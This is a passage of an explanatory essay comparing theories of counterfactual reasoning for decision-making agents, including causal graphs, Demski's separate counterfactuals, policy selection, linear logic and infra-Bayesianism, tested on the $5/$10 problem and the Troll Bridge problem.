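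## Theories of counterfactuals tested on both examples

In both problems, the agent has to work out what utility it would get from an action that it does not take. Proof-based decision theory uses the utility that PA proves would follow, which is 0 for taking the $10 bill and −10 for crossing the bridge. A better theory would assign $10 to taking the $10 bill and treat crossing as probably safe. It would have to give sensible answers even when the "if" part of a conditional contradicts arithmetic, because if a deterministic program returns 5, the claim that it returns 10 is mathematically false, like the claim that 7 is even.

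### Conditionals with an impossible "if" part

Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible, and they disagree about whether any counterpossibles are false. On the standard account of counterfactuals, developed by Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973), "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is true when Y holds in all the possible worlds where X happens that are similar enough to ours. If X is impossible, there are no such worlds where Y could fail, so the conditional is true whatever Y is. In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, Williamson gives two examples that seem incompatible, "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be different" and "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be the same". Whales are mammals by nature and presumably couldn't have been fish, so both sentences are true on the standard account.

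The same holds for a program that takes the $5. "If it had taken the $10, it would have got $10" is true, and so is "if it had taken the $10, it would have got nothing". The standard account therefore helps the agent no more than material implication does.

Critics of the standard account add impossible worlds, in which impossible things happen, and rank them alongside possible worlds by similarity to ours. Some counterpossibles can then be false. Williamson defends the standard account as the better theory overall and explains away the intuitions against it. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, tries to break this stalemate with examples from mathematics that don't rest on intuition.

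His examples concern three problems that no algorithm can solve. The validity problem is to decide which sentences of predicate logic are logically valid, and the halting problem is to decide which programs eventually stop. The third problem is to decide which sentences of arithmetic are true. Now compare two conditionals:

- If an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could also solve the halting problem.
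- If an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could also decide arithmetical truth.

Mathematicians accept "If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be too" but reject "If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be too," although both have the same impossible "if" part. Their reason is a theorem that a machine with an oracle for the validity problem can decide halting but not arithmetical truth.

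Jenny argues that a branch of computability theory studies conditionals like these. If all counterpossibles were true, every unsolvable problem would reduce to every other, and the field would have nothing to study beyond the division between solvable and unsolvable problems. They can't all be false either, because the conditional about halting is true. He thinks philosophers should revise their account of counterfactuals rather than conclude that an established science has no subject matter.

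Even if he is right that some counterpossibles are false, we still need to know which ones. In his examples, the ranking of impossible worlds comes from the mathematics of oracles, but we have no similar ranking for the worlds in which an agent crosses a bridge that it doesn't cross. The levels used earlier to calculate what each agent does resemble impossible worlds. The agent that checks crossing first crosses only at the level where PA is inconsistent, so if we rank the worlds by those levels, the bridge blows up. To get a safe crossing, we would have to prefer a world in which PA is consistent but the program returns something that its code doesn't produce.

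### Why a decision theory might need counterpossibles

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent needs counterpossibles to deal with copies of itself. CDT imagines a different physical action while leaving the agent's program unchanged, so it defects against a twin. To see that its twin would cooperate too, the agent has to imagine their shared program producing a different output, which is logically impossible. The problem extends beyond exact copies, since an AI system might face a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know its code well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate.

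Some counterpossibles seem clear. Many computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Soares and Fallenstein point out that we can imagine how encryption on the internet would fail if P = NP, and that this reasoning would seem just as good after someone proved P ≠ NP.

They knew of no formal method that would do this for decisions. They ask which laws of logic a program would break by returning something other than what it actually returns, and what would happen to the other programs. They allow that these questions may have no good answer.

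### Cutting the action out of the world

CDT cuts the links between an action and its causes, and this method succeeds on both examples. In the $5/$10 problem, the agent sets its action to "take $10" and follows the effects, which gives a utility of 10. A proof that it will take the $5 doesn't change this result, because the proof concerns what leads to the action. In the Troll Bridge problem, crossing has no effect on whether PA is consistent, so the agent keeps whatever probability it gave to an inconsistency and crosses if that is below 1/2. The method has familiar drawbacks. Someone has to draw the causal graph and find the agent's action in it, and the agent defects against its twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

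A logical graph is meant to remove the second drawback by including a node for the program itself, so that changing the node changes the twin's move too. Soares and Fallenstein show that drawing such a graph requires more than finding perfect copies of the program. Suppose the opponent makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0, or 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.4. The agent should cooperate, but only a graph that combines the program with a source of randomness shows this.

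The graph also needs a rule for passing changes from one logical fact to another, and whether the bridge is safe to cross depends on that rule. For the agent that checks crossing first, PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. If changes spread along every provable equivalence, then PA is inconsistent in the counterfactual where the agent crosses, and the bridge blows up. The bridge is safe if changes spread only from a program to what depends on it, but that rule would not carry a change from the agent to a differently written program that provably does the same thing, as the graph is supposed to do. A successful rule would have to follow the equivalence between two programs and ignore the equivalence between a program and a statement about PA. None of the work discussed here provides such a rule, so logical graphs don't yet settle whether crossing is safe.

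### Imagining a simpler agent

On LessWrong, Hickman proposed a repair for the $5/$10 problem that needs no graph. The world program takes the agent as an input, and the agent asks what the world would return if it were given a slightly different agent. In simplified notation:

```
Doing(self, a):  a copy of self that simply returns a in this situation

A(self):  search for proofs of sentences of the form
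              "U(Doing(self, 5)) = x and U(Doing(self, 10)) = y"
          if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
          otherwise, return 10
```

This is Demski and Garrabrant's agent with one change, which breaks the Löbian proof. The original proof needed the conditional "if A() = 10, then U() = 0", which is true whenever the agent takes the $5. The new agent replaces that conditional with the statement that the world returns 0 when given a program that returns 10, which is false whatever the real agent does. If PA is sound, it doesn't prove this statement, so the agent takes the $10.

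A reader agreed that the repair works but replied that it is basically CDT, since replacing the agent with one that returns 10 amounts to setting the action by hand. The reader doubted that it would solve the problems that had made people want proof-based agents, such as the absent-minded driver problem, in which the driver can't tell two junctions apart. Hickman answered that the aim was only to let agents that reason about themselves make very simple decisions. The repair also resembles the substitution that readers had suggested to Slepnev in 2010, which doesn't replace a copy of the agent written in different code.

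Hickman also found a case where the repair does badly. Suppose the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can read the agent's code and cooperates only if doing so makes the agent cooperate. When the agent imagines itself cooperating, it imagines a program that always cooperates. The other player would defect against such a program, because the program would cooperate anyway, and would also defect against a program that always defects. The agent therefore expects the other player to defect whatever it does, so it defects too. Hickman accepts this drawback of ignoring the difference between reliably making a choice and committing to it beforehand.

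Hickman didn't apply the repair to the bridge, but the result for the original troll can be worked out. A program that simply crosses gets 10 if PA is consistent and −10 otherwise. If PA is sound, it proves neither outcome, so the agent isn't certain of an explosion, which is the uncertainty Demski asked for. An agent that searches for proofs must then take its default action, while one that weighs probabilities crosses if it thinks PA is probably consistent. A troll that inspects the agent's reasons would be a problem for the repair, because the imagined program has no reasons and its outcome may differ from the real agent's.

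### Demski's betting argument

Demski's proposal in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* begins with an argument against CDT, which he defines broadly as any theory in which an agent's counterfactual expectations can differ from its conditional expectations. EDT uses only conditional expectations. Demski claims that a bookmaker can take money from any agent whose two kinds of expectation differ.

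Suppose, for example, that an agent at the bridge is certain that the bridge blows up, given that it crosses, but its counterfactual probability of an explosion if it crosses is only 0.1. The agent can't predict what it will decide, so it assigns a probability of 0.5 to crossing. The bets are too small to affect its choice.

1. Before the agent decides, the bookmaker sells it a ticket for 90 cents. The ticket pays $1 if the agent crosses and the bridge blows up, and the bookmaker refunds the price if the agent wades. By the agent's conditional beliefs, the ticket is worth a full dollar if it crosses, so it buys.
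2. The agent also accepts an even bet on its own choice. It wins 35 cents if it crosses and pays 35 cents if it wades.
3. When the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 20 cents if the agent crosses. The agent judges its options by its counterfactual beliefs, which make the ticket worth 10 cents, so it plans to sell.

If the agent crosses, it has paid 90 cents and received 20 and 35, so it is down 35 cents. If it wades, it gets its 90 cents back but loses the 35-cent bet. It therefore loses 35 cents either way, though it accepted each bet willingly. An agent that used its conditional beliefs throughout would have refused to sell the ticket for 20 cents.

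If the agent assigns probability p to crossing, the bookmaker can adjust the even bet to win a guaranteed 70p cents from the agent. This loss shrinks as p falls and is zero when the agent is sure it won't cross. The argument therefore doesn't apply to an action the agent is certain it won't take, such as taking the $10 in the $5/$10 problem.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), published in a philosophy journal, makes a related argument. It describes a single choice in which CDT loses money in expectation, then extends it to a series of bets on which a follower of CDT is certain to lose money overall. According to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat, who had used Troll Bridge to argue for CDT, came to accept Demski's version.

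One reader thought the argument was weaker for an agent that is part of its world, because it relies on a trader outside that world. Another asked why an agent should worry about trades that its surroundings don't allow anyone to offer. Demski agreed that this was a weakness, but he gives weight to such arguments because the rules they lead to tend to be attractive for other reasons.

### The line that Demski removes

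The betting argument favours EDT, but an EDT agent won't cross the bridge. To resolve this, Demski proposes to make counterfactual and conditional expectations agree in every situation that actually arises, but to calculate them separately so that they can differ inside a hypothetical argument. The proof that stops the probabilistic agent from crossing is such an argument. It supposes that PA proves D, the sentence "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10", and that the agent crosses anyway. The third line of the proof is that crossing had an expected utility of −10, so the agent can only have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll punishes crossing for that reason.

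Demski removes that third line. A proof of D lowers the conditional expectation of crossing to −10, but the agent chooses by the counterfactual expectation, which can stay at 10. Within the hypothetical argument, the agent may therefore have crossed because crossing looked good. The troll doesn't punish crossing for that reason, so the explosion no longer follows. Without it, the argument doesn't establish □D → D, the premise needed to apply Löb's theorem.

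Without that line, this proof of D fails, and nothing else forces the conditional expectation down to −10. It can equal the counterfactual expectation of 10, so the bookmaker has no difference to exploit. The agent crosses without having to act against a proof of D, because it never finds one.

A reader of *Troll Bridge* objected that such an agent would ignore conclusive evidence, since it would still expect 10 from crossing even if it had proved that crossing yields −10. Demski replied, "This is precisely the sacrifice I'm making in order to solve Troll Bridge." He thinks any solution must do something similar, because an agent that always expects what its actions logically entail will refuse to cross. In his view, expecting 10 in that hypothetical case would conflict with logic but not with experience, and an agent that has often crossed similar bridges safely has good reason to expect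 10.

### Where the agent's counterfactuals would come from

Demski gave up his early doubts about CDT's answer to the bridge problem when he compared counterfactuals with probabilities. Probability theory sets conditions that any sensible set of beliefs must meet, such as the probabilities of rain and no rain adding up to 1, but it doesn't determine which beliefs people should start with. A theory of counterfactuals could do the same.

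The most permissive theory Demski considers mainly requires that if the agent believes doing B would lead to A, and it does B, then A must happen. Everything else is a matter of opinion. In the $5/$10 problem, the agent's opinion about the $10 bill stays meaningful even when the agent is certain it will take the $5, so it needs no chicken rule. A spurious proof that the $10 yields nothing need not change that opinion either. But the condition also permits an agent that believes the $10 is worthless. That agent takes the $5 and discovers its mistake only if it decides to test its belief. Demski would have it experiment whenever the information seems worth the cost, instead of at random.

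Experiments may not be enough. Demski works through a version of Newcomb's problem in which the small box always holds $1 and the big box holds $10 only if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take just the big box. Let p be the agent's probability of taking one box. One group of traders in the agent's market of beliefs bets that the contents are already fixed, so that taking one box yields $10p and taking both yields $(1 + 10p). Another group bets that taking one box yields $10 and taking both yields $1.

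Suppose the agent tries one box and gets $10. Both groups now agree on what one box yields, but they still disagree about taking both. The first group concludes that the big box was full, so taking both would have yielded $11. The second group had bet on $1. No experiment can settle that bet, because the agent didn't take both boxes. The market's price stays near 11, so the second group seems to lose its money even though it predicted every actual result correctly. If the bets had been conditional on taking both boxes, the traders would have got their stakes back.

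Demski wants a stricter theory that would avoid this outcome. It would make counterfactual and conditional expectations converge with experience, but a proof of D would not determine what the agent expects from crossing. He considers a new kind of bet on what happens if the agent crosses, which the market refunds if it doesn't. Traders can normally assemble such a bet from simpler ones, but then a proof of D makes the bet on a safe crossing worthless at once. Demski would make the bet a single contract that traders can't split into simpler bets. A trader who bet on an explosion after seeing a proof of D would then profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up. He admits that this "sounds like a huge hack", and he has not worked it out in detail.

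He also left open whether a counterfactual is a sentence with a probability of its own or only a probability that the agent assigns to a result. Stalnaker had proposed something similar to the first option for ordinary conditionals, with the probability of "if A, then B" always equal to P(B | A). If we split the cases by whether B is true, this gives

P(if A, then B) = P(B | A and B) × P(B) + P(B | A and not B) × P(not B) = 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(not B) = P(B).

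P(B | A) would then always equal P(B), so learning that the agent had crossed could never change the probability of an explosion. Demski considers Stalnaker's proposal unworkable for this reason and suspects that his own version might fail in the same way.

### A troll for Demski's agent

A troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll punishes everyone who doesn't reason like EDT. EDT doesn't cross, so nobody could cross safely, and the agent would no longer seem to be missing an easy way across.

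One reader suggested considering an agent that derives its counterfactuals in some system X, separate from PA, and a troll that blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X can reason about itself as PA can, the original proof works again with X in place of PA. To avoid this, X would have to lack some rule of inference that PA has. The reader thought the agent could then use the weaker logic for everything and wouldn't need a separate system for counterfactuals.

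Demski answers that his X is extremely weak, since counterfactuals are allowed to violate logic. But he accepts the serious concern that a learner that starts without any logic may come to believe something like PA strongly enough to stop crossing. His own system might also fail if the wrong traders start out rich. He says he isn't ruling out agents that refuse to cross: "I'm making the definition of rational agent broad enough that crossing is permissible."

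He has therefore argued for his verdicts on both examples but not proved them. In 2021, he called the problem of counterfactuals mostly settled, provided the mathematics works out, and listed what remained to be proved. A later commenter claimed to have a fairly simple theory under which an agent handles Troll Bridge correctly and cooperates with copies of itself, but said that the theory was not yet fully formal and didn't explain how an agent would learn.

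### Choosing a policy before thinking further

Another proposal, from *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, limits what the agent knows when it commits to a policy. The agent uses a short run of its market of beliefs to choose how it will use a longer run. If the longer run takes n steps, the short one might take log(n), or about 14 steps when n is a million.

With exploration, such an agent takes the $10, but at the bridge its short run eventually includes the Löbian proof. Richard Ngo suggested adding an even earlier run, which with the same rule would have fewer than three steps, to decide how to use the short one. Demski preferred to look for something better in principle. *Predictable Exploration* considers a series of such stages and finds that one must still specify the earliest stage that deserves any power. Beliefs formed too early are nearly worthless, but waiting too long means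 they already include the harmful knowledge.

An agent could also think for as long as it likes, then return to its earlier beliefs whenever it regrets what it has learned. Demski argues against this with a predictor that rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has realised that the predictor does this. An agent that realises this and then erases the thought no longer knows which action to take, but the predictor still punishes it.

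Choosing a policy early can help an agent deal with predictors, which respond to what the agent would do in various situations, but it doesn't explain what would have happened if the agent had crossed the bridge. Demski himself wrote in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that the method didn't promise the kind of insight one would want from a real solution.

### Actions that use up the chance to act

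Jessica Taylor, who has written several posts on counterfactuals, tried to model the $5/$10 problem in linear logic. In ordinary logic, one can use a premise as often as one likes. In linear logic, using a premise consumes it, as buying a candy bar for $1 consumes the dollar. Taylor's model begins with a premise called Start and two rules:

- From Start, the agent can reach End with $5.
- From Start, the agent can reach End with $10.

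Each rule uses up Start, so no proof can apply both. The agent could have done otherwise only in the sense that, before acting, it was free to construct either proof. Once it has acted, there is no fact about what the other rule would have given. The agent looks for the proof with the highest payoff, so it takes the $10.

Taylor then adds the agent's source code. After taking a bill, the agent may conclude that its program returns that choice, but it can't use this rule to find out beforehand what it will do. Suppose it learned in advance that its program returns "five". It could then plan to take the $10, derive a contradiction, and from that prove a payoff of $1,000,000. Since it wants the highest payoff it can prove, it would take the $10, so it can't have correctly learned that it would take the $5. As Taylor says, this is essentially the same solution as in Benson-Tilsen's paper.

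A reader asked what linear logic adds, since the spurious proofs disappear for a reason that was already known. Taylor answered that the model needs no infinite search, handles decisions with several steps, and works for agents that don't know their own code. The reader also thought a strict version might do harm, because an agent that could use the fact "my program takes one box" only once couldn't apply it both to the predictor and to its own choice. Taylor's model avoids this by letting the agent reuse facts about programs.

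Taylor's post doesn't discuss the bridge, and its model doesn't seem to help there. An agent that plans to cross can also plan to conclude afterwards that its program returns "cross". If PA proves that this program crosses only when PA is inconsistent, the agent can then prove that its plan ends in an explosion. Linear logic prevents the agent from using its choice as a premise too early, but the argument at the bridge uses the choice only after the imagined crossing.

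### Learners that assume less about the world

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, it is for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true one, and it uses sets of probability distributions instead of single distributions. A hypothesis may describe only some features of the world. If the world has those features, the agent should eventually do at least as well as the hypothesis guarantees.

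In the replies to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, one of the theory's developers told Demski that learning works if no action has irreversible bad effects. A simple case is a world divided into separate rounds, with a finite list of hypotheses. The agent can treat each hypothesis like a slot machine and play the more rewarding ones more often. In a repeated $5/$10 problem, such an agent should learn to take the $10, because no proof about its own behaviour can stop it from trying that bill.

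Infra-Bayesianism is harder to judge on the Troll Bridge problem because it doesn't require an agent's beliefs to respect logic, and an interesting version of the problem is hard to design without that requirement. Demski finds it plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would cross, since they would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept them off a safe bridge. But their success wouldn't explain what correct reasoning about the bridge looks like. The theory's developer suggested studying the problem in a version of the theory that includes its own logic, but didn't know what the result would be.

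### Whether anyone needs a formal repair

In *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a response to Taylor's model, Chris Leong complains that the $5/$10 problem only comes from using a logical "if" where a counterfactual "if" belonged. He also warns that formal models can obscure more than they reveal unless people use them very carefully.

Hickman's repair supports Leong's diagnosis of the $5/$10 problem, because the spurious proof disappears once the logical "if" is replaced with a question about a different program. But after the replacement, the agent can no longer assume that a differently written copy of itself will make the same choice. Leong's diagnosis identifies which "if" to avoid but doesn't specify how a better one should treat copies.

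A commenter under *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argued that one small error invalidates a proof, so the Troll Bridge result about perfect logical agents may not hold even roughly for real ones. The commenter compared it to a theorem that holds for exactly elliptical orbits but fails for any orbit slightly out of shape. Demski had already pointed out that agents that use probabilities also fail to cross, as long as their expectations respect logic, but the commenter still suspected that the problem came from special features of the model.

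The same exchange brought out a difference between everyday counterfactuals and the ones needed for decisions. Demski thinks that everyday counterfactuals usually describe what someone would have expected from an earlier or more detached point of view. For example, "If it had rained, we wouldn't have come" describes what one could reasonably have predicted before the trip. To make a decision, an agent needs a value for each action that stays meaningful even when it knows it won't take that action. A completely successful analysis of ordinary speech might therefore still not give the agent a value for taking the $10 bill.

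### The proposals compared

In the table, "argued" marks a verdict supported by an informal argument rather than a proof. The first row gives the repaired proof-based agent for comparison.

| Proposal | $5/$10 problem | Bridge | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable conditionals with the chicken rule | Takes the $10 | Stays off, if the troll fits the agent's code | Often can't foresee its own choice |
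| Cutting the action out of a causal graph | Takes the $10 | Crosses if PA seems probably consistent | Needs a graph; defects against copies |
| Changing a program in a logical graph | Takes the $10 (argued) | No definite verdict | No rule for passing on logical changes |
| Imagining a simpler agent | Takes the $10 | With probabilities, crosses if PA seems probably consistent (argued) | Misses differently written copies; ignores responses to the agent's reasons |
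| Demski's separate counterfactuals | Takes the $10 if it starts with or learns the right value (argued) | May cross (argued) | Expectations can conflict with logic; the theory is unfinished |
| Choosing a policy early | Takes the $10 if it explores (argued) | Eventually stops crossing (argued) | No principled way to say how early |
| Linear logic | Takes the $10 | Stays off if it knows its code (argued) | Relies on an earlier repair |
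| Infra-Bayesian learning | Learns to take the $10 (argued) | Probably learns to cross (argued) | Doesn't explain the correct reasoning |
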